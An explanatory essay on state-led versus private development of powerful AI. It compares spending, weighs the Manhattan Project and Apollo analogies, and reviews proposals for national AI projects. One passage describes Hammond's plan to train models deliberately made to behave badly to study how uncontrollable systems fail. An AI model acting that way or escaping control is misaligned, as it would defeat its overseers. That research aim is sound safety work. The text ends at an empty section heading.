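# Should States or Private Firms Develop Powerful AI, and Whom Does the Public Trust?

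## What would state-led AI development mean?

In state-led AI development, a government sets the goal, supplies the money and directs the work, even if private firms do much of it. Advocates often have in mind the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. At the end of 2026, by contrast, companies decide what to build, raise the money and sell the result, while governments regulate them to varying degrees. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that because private firms lead at the frontier, commercial incentives are likely to shape how AI's abilities develop and spread.

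The dispute is about powerful AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the best current models, including any that would match or exceed human experts across most tasks. Writers also often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, and superintelligence, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for either, and some writers define the threshold by effects instead. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), uses "transformative AI" for AGI capable enough to have profound effects on the economy, the labour market and national security.

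### How companies make a frontier model

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which hold nothing useful at the start of training. A program feeds the model text with the next word withheld, compares the model's guess with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next guess. It repeats this over trillions of words. The resulting model can continue any passage but is a poor assistant, so staff train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing code that must pass a test. They then test the model for ability and danger, and the company decides whether to release it.

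A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, so it can still change the model or cut a customer off. Or it can publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then copy and run the model, and nobody can recall it.

The expensive input is compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. Google told investors that about 65% of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of around six years, and the rest on data centres, which last longer (quoted in Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). A government that bought a frontier-scale machine with a single appropriation would therefore need to fund a replacement within a decade. It would also need researchers, who are scarce and, unlike chips, have to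 be persuaded. Stanford University's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) finds that the United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but that the number moving there has dropped 89% since 2017.

Few organisations can train the most capable AI models of their time. Those that do, known as frontier developers, are nearly all companies. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models. Their competitors include Meta, xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek. Industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to the Stanford index as quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. Writing in mid-2025, Bostrom knew of no national government or international organisation running a frontier project, though he allowed that one might exist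 in secret.

### Five functions

"Public or private?" sounds like one question. It contains at least five, and a different body can be the answer to each:

- Who pays for the chips, the electricity and the staff?
- Who owns the company, the data centres and the weights?
- Who operates the system, that is, trains the model and keeps it running?
- Who decides on its use: which customers get it, and for what purposes?
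- Who oversees all of this, with the power to inspect and if necessary to stop it?

American weapons show that a state can control the development of a technology without owning the companies that build it. Bostrom points out that private companies such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman build most advanced US defence equipment, and that the government typically owns no part of them. It still controls them because it is their main buyer, issues their security clearances, limits what they may share with foreigners, stations its own employees in their plants, and can make them put its orders first under the Defense Production Act. When a fighter aircraft is finished, the air force owns and flies it, and political leaders decide where it is used. Private companies also built the hardware for the Apollo programme, and the government paid for it.

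The analogy between buying aircraft and buying AI fails when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the firm still operates the model and can alter it after an agency has bought access. The state gets the kind of control it has over a purchased jet only if the contract hands over the model's weights or puts the model on government machines.

Ownership can also bring profits without much control. Bostrom sketches an AI company with three classes of shares, all with a claim on profits, that carry one, ten or a thousand votes per share. A treasury that held only the one-vote shares could collect a great deal of money and have almost no say in the company's decisions.

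### The range of arrangements

At the private end, firms are subject to the same laws, courts and consumer protection as any other business. They may add voluntary standards and internal review boards. Under licensing, only approved organisations may train or run the strongest models. This determines who oversees the models, but not whether the operator is public or private. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a review of such proposals for the research organisation RAND, notes that approved operators could include government laboratories and universities as well as companies.

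Three other arrangements add public money or property without displacing the firms. Under a government contract, an agency pays a company for a model or a service. With a public stake, the state or a public fund owns shares in an AI company, with or without voting rights. A public option is a publicly owned model or computing service that people can use alongside private ones. Some governments are backing national or regional models, such as the United Arab Emirates' Falcon series and Singapore's SEA-LION, though Stanford HAI describes the footprint of such efforts as limited.

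In a public-private partnership, government and firms share funding, control or operation. A RAND paper describes one version in which companies, universities and public laboratories would run powerful models jointly under common security rules. A project is not a public-private partnership just because the government endorses it. Stargate, a plan to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres by 2029, was launched at the White House with the president present, but Stanford HAI lists it as a joint venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. The launch did not change who performs any of the five functions.

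The most extensive form of state-led development within one country is a single national project, in which a state-led programme merges or replaces the competing frontier developers. The best-known route to it is nationalisation, the transfer of a company's ownership or control to the state. Bostrom notes that a government could instead require a licence for frontier work and grant only one, to a company that still had private shareholders. A multinational project spreads the roles across several states. The usual models are the European physics laboratory CERN and the satellite consortium Intelsat, whose member countries held shares and voted largely in proportion to their investment in the system and their use of it.

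The table gives the typical holder of each function. Real cases mix the rows.

| Arrangement | Pays | Owns | Operates | Decides on use | Oversees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms under general law | Firms and investors | Firms and investors | Firms | Firms | Courts and general regulators |
| Licensed firms | Firms and investors | Firms and investors | Licence holders | Licence holders, within its terms | Licensing authority |
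| Government contract | State, for what it orders | Usually the firm | Firm or agency | Agency, within the contract | Contracting agency and regulators |
| Public stake | Investors, sometimes the state | Private holders and the state | Firm | Firm; the state too if its shares carry votes | Regulators |
| Public option | State | State | Public body or contractor | Public body | Legislature and auditors |
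| Public-private partnership | Both | As agreed | Either or both | As agreed | Government, which is also a partner |
| Single national project | Mainly the state | State, or one chosen firm | Agency or chosen firm | State | Other branches of the same state |
| Multinational project | Member states | Joint body | Joint body or contractors | Members, by vote | Members |

A single national project is state-led. A contract or partnership can be too, if the government sets the goal and pays. Even a strict licence or a large government shareholding does not make development state-led, because the firm still chooses what to build. Supporters and opponents of "public control" of AI may mean any of these arrangements.

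### The gap between private and public spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital investments in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Amazon accounts for $220 billion of that and Alphabet, which owns Google, for up to $205 billion. The total is approaching annual US defence spending, which is roughly $1 trillion. It somewhat overstates AI investment because it covers everything these firms build. For example, according to Fitzgerald, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter.

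The US government spends far less on AI than the largest technology companies do. It put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A national commission had recommended $16 billion for that year and $32 billion for the next. Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion in AI-related federal contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent ten times that total in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

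In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) quote a CNAS estimate that the private sector invests roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar allocated to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US National Science Foundation programme that gives researchers and teachers access to computing power, data and training. The figure looks right on a rough check. Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* puts federal funding for the NAIRR pilot at $30 million, and 23,000 times that is $690 billion. The four largest spenders' combined plans for 2026 were a little over $640 billion in January and $720–740 billion by October. So the estimate probably compares a year of corporate construction with the pilot's federal budget. Using the five-company total of $828 billion instead gives a ratio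 of about 27,600 to one.

NAIRR is a poor measure of what the American state spends on AI, because its purpose is to help researchers whom the market leaves out, not to train a frontier model. Its pilot supported more than 600 research and education projects. All non-defence federal spending on AI research is a more meaningful comparison, and the corporate figure is still about 250 times larger.

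NAIRR also shows that a public option can be partly private. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, it works with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. Some of its computing runs on the commercial clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The federal government put $30 million into the pilot, alongside $20 million in Microsoft cloud credits and another $30 million in support, mostly time on Nvidia machines. Companies therefore supplied more of the value than the government did. The programme is now becoming permanent, with a new operations centre that GovExec (2026) reported in September.

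The imbalance between private and state investment is largest in the United States. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion there and $12.4 billion in China. But Chinese government funds have also invested an estimated $184 billion in AI firms since 2000, according to Quartz's report on the Stanford index. In China, the state is a major funder even when a company owns and operates the model.

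A government could fund a frontier programme for less than the full $828 billion, because much of that capacity serves ordinary customers, but it would still need far more than any research budget it has now. It would be cheaper to let investors keep paying while the government takes over some other function, for instance by licensing the firms or acquiring voting rights in them. This is one reason to consider who pays separately from who has control when judging a proposal.

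### Trust to build, to operate and to regulate

Running AI and overseeing it are also separate questions in public opinion. In March and April 2025, RAND researchers asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, then reported the answers as views on who should oversee it. They reasoned, plausibly, that the public thinks more readily about who runs a system than about how governance is structured. But respondents could pick only one answer, so somebody who wanted Google to run the models and a federal agency to inspect them could not say so. The choices also included both "private firms" and "no oversight necessary", which are answers to different questions.

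Building, operating and regulating powerful AI each call for a different kind of trust. Trusting an organisation to build it means believing that the organisation has the skill to make the system work and the care to make it safe. An operator also needs restraint, because it could use the system against its users or rivals. A regulator needs enough expertise to understand the system and enough independence to say no to whoever runs it. Air travellers make these distinctions without noticing. They rely on a manufacturer, an airline and a safety agency, but few would want the agency to design the aircraft or the airline to certify it.

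A government or a firm could be good at one of these jobs and bad at another. A poll in which most people say companies cannot regulate themselves is evidence that people want an outside regulator. It does not by itself support creating a government laboratory, which would need an outside regulator too.

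## How far does the comparison with Apollo and the Manhattan Project hold?

People who want a government AI programme cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo because both worked. In each case, the US government set out to make something that no company was trying to sell, and succeeded within a decade. The comparison is now common in Washington. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that a congressional commission used it in 2024, and that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. Whether the comparison is useful for policy depends on how the two programmes ran and how much AI resembles a bomb or a Moon landing.

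### How the two programmes ran

The Manhattan Project was an army programme. President Franklin Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval for an atomic bomb in January 1942. The Army Corps of Engineers set up a special district to manage the work, and General Leslie Groves ran the project. Nobody knew which way of making bomb fuel would succeed at scale, so the army paid for two: uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium production at Hanford in Washington State. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bomb. Companies and universities did most of the work for the army. The chemical firm DuPont built and ran Hanford, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. At the project's peak in 1944, roughly 125,000 people worked on it. The first test came in July 1945, and the United States used the bomb against Japan the next month on President Truman's decision.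 A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1946.

Few legislators knew what the Manhattan Project money was for. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) reports that when members of Congress inquired, the secretary of war discouraged them from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funds while they "remained completely in the dark". An early estimate had put the cost at about $148 million through 1944, but spending through 1946 came to $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much.

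Apollo was a civilian program with a public goal. Congress created the space agency NASA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik. In May 1961 President Kennedy announced the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back before the decade ended, so voters and the Soviet Union knew both the target and the deadline. NASA's first administrator, Keith Glennan, disliked adding to the government payroll and wanted to strengthen the aerospace industry, so he contracted out most of the work. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), a working paper on the economics of the space race, reports that NASA's own staff grew from 10,200 to 34,300 between 1960 and 1965, while its contractors' workforce grew from 30,500 to 376,700. In 1965 private companies employed 90% of the people working for NASA, and universities 1.7%.

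The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme with the federal energy technology research that followed the 1973 oil crisis. The energy programme is a useful comparison because, like AI, it was meant to lead to products for ordinary buyers.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Federal energy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–46 | 1960–73 | 1974–2008 |
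| Goal | An atomic bomb | Land people on the Moon and return them | Diverse, commercially viable and clean energy |
| Customer | Government | Government | Private buyers |
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Apollo's 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) covers the Moon programme alone. Kantor and Whalley note that NASA as a whole received over 0.7% in the mid-1960s, and some writers use that larger number in comparisons without saying so.

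### What 0.4% of GDP means today

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts 0.4% of current US GDP at $100 billion. This is a little low, because it implies a GDP of $25 trillion. US GDP passed $30 trillion in 2025, so 0.4% is about $120 billion.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, about six times what a government would spend if it repeated Apollo's peak effort in proportion to the economy. Even Meta, which plans to spend the least of the four, would spend more than that government, at $135–145 billion by Fitzgerald's October tally.

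The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than the total cost of the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined. The two projects cost $120 billion in 2008 dollars, or about $180 billion now, since prices have risen by roughly half. Not all of the companies' spending is for AI, but if only half of their 2026 spending went on American AI, it would still be about three times the Apollo peak.

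Both programmes also took place when the state dominated research. During the space race the government spent about 2% of GDP on research and development and business about 1%, but the shares have since swapped (Pethokoukis, 2025, *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks*). NASA could offer engineers the most exciting work and the largest contracts in the country. An AI agency would have to compete for researchers and chips with firms that already spend more.

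Who funds a project also affects how easily it can be stopped. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. The project had no shareholders, whereas investors have put a great deal of money into AI companies. A government that halted or took over those companies' work would have to deal with the losses.

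### What Apollo yielded

Apollo met its goal in July 1969, and NASA landed five more crews by the end of 1972. Politicians have often also credited the program with making the whole economy more inventive. This claim is hard to test because NASA gave its contracts to firms that were already good at the relevant engineering and might have grown anyway.

To get round this problem, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA assessments of Soviet space technology as a list of what any space programme needed. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies to find which industries in which counties happened to have the right skills before Sputnik. This measure did not depend on NASA's own choices. They then compared the growth of those industries with that of others, before and after the space race, from 1947 to 1992.

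Employment, capital and value added in the favoured industries rose by something like 35 to 50 percent, Kantor said in *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association podcast interview. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. Firms hired more people and produced more without becoming noticeably more productive, and the results were much the same in the early 1990s. The final article, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), calls the programme's economic effects "only modest".

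They estimate that each dollar of space spending raised local output by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The exact number is somewhat doubtful, since the 2023 version of the paper put it at $1.60. But that version also used a higher benchmark for general government spending, about $1.80, so Apollo raised local output no more per dollar than general spending did in either version.

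The study covers manufacturing in large urban counties. It leaves out NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres, as well as any benefits in other sectors or abroad, so the working paper treats its estimates of technological spillovers as lower bounds. An invention that spread evenly across the country would also be hard to detect by comparing places. Still, the study undermines the expectation that a moonshot will automatically pay for itself. Kantor explains that engineers combined and sped up existing ideas. Whalley advises judging such a programme by how much one values the mission itself.

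This finding applies less to AI than it may seem to. Nobody outside NASA had a use for a lunar module, but millions of people can use a capable AI model. The finding applies most directly to a programme that builds AI for the state's own purposes and hopes that the rest of the economy will benefit.

### What Americans thought of it

Although Apollo is popular in retrospect, most Americans at the time thought it was a poor use of money. Launius (2003) collected the surveys in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* and found only one point in the 1960s when more than half the public thought Apollo worth its cost. This was during the first landing, in July 1969, when 53% thought so. Throughout the decade, between 45% and 60% said the government was spending too much on space. In 1961, Gallup found 58% against the Moon mission and 33% for it, according to Pessimists Archive's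 *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing* (2025). The majority support of July 1969 did not last, and in a Harris poll of April 1970, cited by The New Atlantis, 56% said the landing had not been worth it and 39% said it had.

Launius warns that answers about funding in these polls change a good deal with the wording of the question, and 1960s pollsters did not always keep the wording the same. Opposition to space spending was also fairly shallow. In the summer of 1965, a third of the public wanted to cut the space budget, 16% wanted to raise it, and about half wanted neither. People also liked NASA, even if they were reluctant to fund it. Over 70% had a favourable impression of the agency in polls from 1978 to 1999.

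Launius concludes that the United States went to the Moon for pragmatic Cold War reasons and that the public accepted this without much enthusiasm. So a large state programme can succeed without strong public support, and its success doesn't show that people wanted it.

Kennedy himself looked for ways out of the commitment, according to slides published by the National Academies. One possibility was to share it with the Soviet Union. According to an essay on ZNetwork, Kennedy asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in June 1961, weeks after announcing the goal, "Why don't we do it together?" Khrushchev wanted progress on disarmament first. Kennedy raised cooperation in space again in a letter in 1962 and publicly proposed a joint lunar mission at the United Nations in September 1963. Khrushchev refused, fearing that it would expose Soviet missile technology. His son Sergei said in 1997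 that Khrushchev had changed his mind by early November 1963, but Kennedy died that month and the idea lapsed. So even in the standard example of a technological race, one side offered more than once to cooperate instead, though the evidence that the other would eventually have accepted is Sergei's recollection.

Americans are less confident about the AI race than they were about the space race in 1965. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, in which 15% were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade. In June 1965, 47% told Gallup that the United States led in space research, and 24% named Russia.

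The 1965 question was about the present, while the AI question was about ten years ahead. The 1965 poll also came three weeks after the first American spacewalk, and four years earlier the public had split evenly, 38% to 38%. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) has a closer match to the old question. In June 2026, 12% of Americans said the United States was more advanced in AI, 36% said China was, 18% called them equal and 33% were not sure. The contrast with 1965 therefore remains. But public opinion is a poor measure of who is winning, since American companies make the strongest public models. Progress in AI is harder to judge than progress in space, where everyone could watch the launches.

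People can also want their country to lead in AI without wanting it to develop AI alone. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 42% favoured developing AI with a broad coalition of allies, 19% with a few close allies and 14% independently. Kennedy's offer went further than any of these options because he made it to a rival.

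### Where AI differs from a bomb and a Moon landing

AI development has no clear endpoint like the Manhattan Project's first successful bomb test or Apollo's moon landing. In *Beyond the Space Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, Max Scott argues that progress in AI is continuous and diffuse and that AGI is too poorly defined to serve as a goal. Even if a government chose a test and declared victory when a model passed it, its rivals would keep improving their models, and its programme would have to continue or fall behind.

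The Federation of American Scientists argues that a successful moonshot needs a clear "how" as well as a clear "what", and cites the Human Brain Project as a warning. That programme spent €1 billion over ten years trying to simulate an entire human brain on a computer. It ended in 2023 without doing so, as scientists who thought the technology was nowhere near ready had predicted. AI developers, by contrast, have a method that keeps producing stronger models, but they have no agreed point at which to stop.

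The state was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, so neither had to be cheap or appeal to other buyers. Neither needed what researchers quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* call "widespread adoption by individuals and firms". Energy research did need such adoption, and the Congressional Research Service considers this an important reason why the two programmes are poor models for it. Washington set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to back energy plants that were too risky for industry. It closed in 1986 after oil prices fell, amid environmental objections and administrative problems.

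Most AI, like energy, is sold mainly to businesses and households. A model that the government built only for breaking codes or planning military operations would be much closer to Apollo and the Manhattan Project. The analogy is therefore more persuasive for a defence programme than for state control of AI in general, and people who invoke the Manhattan Project do not always say which they mean.

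Scarce material made the bomb easier to control. Every bomb needs its own enriched uranium or plutonium, so whoever ran the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford controlled how many bombs could be built. Advanced chips are a partial equivalent, and the United States restricts their export to China for that reason. But Chessen and Martell argue that China can partly compensate by using older chips in bulk and more efficiently. More important, model weights can be copied, unlike uranium. Even a state with a monopoly on the best data centres would lose its advantage to anyone who stole the weights and had decent hardware to run them.

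The Manhattan Project began in secret when few people outside physics had heard of nuclear fission, and Soviet spies still infiltrated it. A secret AI project would start from methods that researchers around the world already know, and it would compete with products already on sale. Gibbons quotes two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to releasing a general-purpose, potentially transformative capability to the public.

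Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison helpful in one way. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and members of Congress have proposed laws to limit that power. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic likewise individually decide to release models that could harm millions of people, although the harm would come later, through whoever misused them. The parallel supports a check on whoever decides, but it does not settle whether that person should hold public office. A national AI project modeled on the Manhattan Project would replace several chief executives with one president, who would answer to voters but have fewer competitors.

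In a *Financial Times* column (2026), Tooze criticises the mood of the comparison as much as its accuracy. When people are uncertain, they look to history and tend to choose stories that ended tolerably well for them. We know that the Manhattan Project succeeded and that the Cold War stayed cold, so calling AI a new Manhattan Project makes it sound both urgent and manageable. Tooze adds that the first bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation. The threat to civilisation came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, after the project had ended.

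For Tooze, the main difference is who is in charge. The Manhattan Project was a model of technocratic industrial policy by the state, whereas AI grew out of search engines and advertising and now depends on Wall Street. When AI leaders warn of catastrophe, the public suspects them of seeking rules that would protect their own market position. This is a fair description, but public funding did not remove the profit motive from the nuclear arms race. Tooze also cites an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on that race between 1940 and 1996, and says that much of it went to private contractors who worked hard to keep Washington alarmed.

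### Apollo instead of Manhattan

Some writers accept that AI needs a great national effort and object only to a military one. Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, the US Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, recommend Apollo as the model. They argue that people will adopt AI only if they trust it, and that developing it in secret under military control would raise suspicion faster than anything else. They cite nuclear power, which in their view lost public trust in the United States because people associated it with weapons, despite only 11 deaths in 70 years. They add that a Manhattan-style project could provoke a militarised race with China, which is very good at building power stations and data centres quickly. They also expect AGI to be valuable in so many fields that a country will gain more from applying it widely than from developing it first and restricting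 access.

The objection to secrecy is convincing, particularly for a technology with so many civilian users. Apollo provides weaker support for the rest of the plan. Chessen and Martell credit it with numerous spin-offs and hope that an AI version would unite the nation, but Kantor and Whalley did not find broad economic gains, and most Americans in the 1960s thought the money was badly spent. Chessen and Martell's programme also has seven aims, including wider adoption of AI, safety research, a national data infrastructure, more nuclear power and careful diplomacy with China. Each may be a good idea, but Apollo had one overriding aim and a deadline. Their programme is more like the energy research of the 1970s, which had several goals that sometimes conflicted.

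## Which state-led AI programmes have been proposed?

Most people who propose a state AI programme name it after a past success, as Chessen and Martell did. Since 2023, American writers have called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, a Manhattan Project for AGI, an Apollo programme, an Operation Warp Speed and an "arsenal". The names are a poor guide to what the plans would do. Some would merge the leading AI companies under government direction, while others would leave the companies alone and buy computers or connect power stations.

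### Government-owned computers

In 2024, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for "an Apollo program for the age of AI". In an essay that Government Technology reprinted as *America Needs Apollo Program for AI Race*, he asks the federal government to build more AI supercomputers for work ranging from classified intelligence to biology. Agencies would own and run the machines and use commercial clouds for quick, basic access. Schmidt argues that federal machines are cheaper in the long run. Government clusters usually last about seven years, after which researchers and non-profits could use the old chips. To find staff, he would exempt people with relevant doctorates from the annual cap on H-1B skilled-worker visas.

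A federal task force had estimated that NAIRR, the research computing programme, would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Schmidt calls this far from enough but does not name a figure. His plan also has no deadline or single goal, so it has little in common with Apollo beyond its ambition. It would not change how frontier developers operate.

Samuel Hammond had made a more coercive proposal a year earlier, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a venture overseen by officials at the Energy Department or NIST, the federal standards agency. Its rules would sort research into three tiers, like the safety levels of biological laboratories. Companies could keep extending existing models without interference. To train a model slightly stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the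 time, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. They could do the riskiest training only in government-owned data centres disconnected from outside networks.

Hammond's project would train models far larger than companies could then justify commercially, including some deliberately trained to behave badly, to learn years in advance how such systems fail. Hammond did not want to slow AI down, but if the models proved impossible to control, the project would at least provide evidence for stopping. This looked affordable in 2023. GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train, and Hammond thought several billion dollars would buy an early look at much stronger models. A government with several billion to spend would now be far behind the largest technology companies. The rule about where companies may train dangerous models remains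 more practical, because it depends more on legal authority than on money.

### A merged project to reach AGI first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single national project in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The chapter is mainly a forecast, in which he expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He predicts that the US government will be slow to act until something frightening happens, such as a model helping novices make biological weapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the leading labs. He expects it to then act quickly, as it did in March 2020, when Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP within weeks in response to Covid. In his scenario, the companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers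 move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture of cloud companies, AI developers and the government, perhaps under defence contracts like those of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. This would not require formal nationalisation. The government would command the resulting system and reserve its military uses for itself. Companies could develop civilian uses once the danger had passed.

Aschenbrenner calls the main claim "not normative, but descriptive", yet the chapter also argues for the project. He contends that no private company can protect its weights from Chinese intelligence, that no chief executive should control so powerful a weapon, and that a government project is the only sane option. The forecast and the recommendation should be judged separately, since governments sometimes do unwise things. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism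 Forum, finds it plausible that rising investment will produce AGI and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but denies that a government takeover must follow. It says the government could buy what it needs from private firms, as it does with fighter aircraft.

Aschenbrenner's forecast partly escapes this objection because he counts defence contracts as a version of the project, but this also makes the forecast easier to fulfil and less informative. No merger of this kind had happened by December 2026, though the forecast runs to 2028. The companies have meanwhile found hundreds of billions of dollars a year without funding from Congress, so security and command are now better reasons than money to expect a merger.

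In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It would also tell the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the defence procurement system, so that suppliers would have to fill the project's orders before ordinary ones.

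The recommendation gives few other details. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the method to the executive branch. The recommendation does not specify whether the contractor or the state would hold the finished model. Kuiken also preferred that the US government, rather than China's, have the capability. The commission defines AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded, made a similar request for "moonshot" programmes in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*.

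*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how a US government project to build superintelligence could work in practice. The founders of Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI's national security risks, spent 12 months interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals, special forces operators and data centre executives. Harris and Harris conclude that the Energy Department would probably have to oversee the project because it has experience with supercomputers, energy and nuclear security. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they spoke to, including some in government, doubted that the government could run it day to day, so the department would supervise while the frontier developers did the technical work.

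Private investors would keep paying for more capable models. In return, they would receive profits from any model that the project could sell securely, perhaps in proportion to the companies' market values when they merged. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to fund. Harris and Harris chose this split because the full cost looked too large for Congress to fund. The biggest data centre companies expected to spend $300 billion in 2025, already equal to almost 20% of federal discretionary spending.

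Much of Harris and Harris's report is about sabotage and theft. One special forces operator judged that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data centre that had cost about $2 billion, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take six months to a year. Harris and Harris would build new data centres in remote parts of the American interior. They believe the project's electricity use would make it impossible to hide from China, and they would combine it from the start with operations to delay Chinese AI.

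The interviews are good evidence of specific weaknesses, such as the cheap attack, which Harris and Harris say would also be cheap to prevent. They are weaker evidence that the companies need to merge, because most of the sources are anonymous, redactions hide many of the proposed measures, and Harris and Harris want much of the security work done whether or not a national project goes ahead.

### Coordination without a merger

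Two later proposals would keep the companies separate. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposes aiming for an AI that could do ten years of machine-learning research in one year. The title refers to the US partnership with drug companies that sped up Covid vaccines in 2020. The government would define the goal and the tests, fund a few risky projects in public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate computing and infrastructure, protect the companies from foreign spies, and manage what the companies disclosed.

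Laye was certain that this would achieve the goal within a year, but gave no calculation to support the date. The column also relies on a workshop in which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts about the government's role. They were sceptical that the government could manage AI development directly, since the talent is in a few private labs. Laye says the exercise confirmed that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible, which is too much to conclude from eleven people's forecasts. Operation Warp Speed is also an imperfect analogy, because it reduced manufacturers' risk by ordering doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, whereas AI companies already have plenty of customers and investors. Laye's proposals on security and common tests would add more than further money would.

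*Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a 2026 paper in the Hamiltonian Journal by Benson Pham, a political science graduate, proposes a National AGI Consortium. Pham argues that the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which uses national laboratories to speed up science, lacks a way to draw on private industry's ability to build at scale, and that the consortium would provide one. Its main model is SEMATECH, set up in the 1980s when Japanese firms were overtaking American chipmakers. Fourteen US companies paid half of SEMATECH's $200 million annual budget, and the Defense Department paid the other half. SEMATECH's charter prohibited it from selling chips, so it did not compete with its members.

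Pham's consortium would likewise make no AGI products. It would speed up permits and grid connections, share computing power, and fund research that no single company has enough reason to pay for, such as safety evaluations. Companies would match federal money and hold a majority on the board, while auditors and the Defense Department would monitor the spending. Despite its wartime name, the consortium would be an industry association with public funding, and the state would not direct AGI development. Congress would have to renew it every five years, but Pham also wants to spread its benefits across enough congressional districts to protect it politically, which would make it harder to close if it failed.

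### How large could a national project be?

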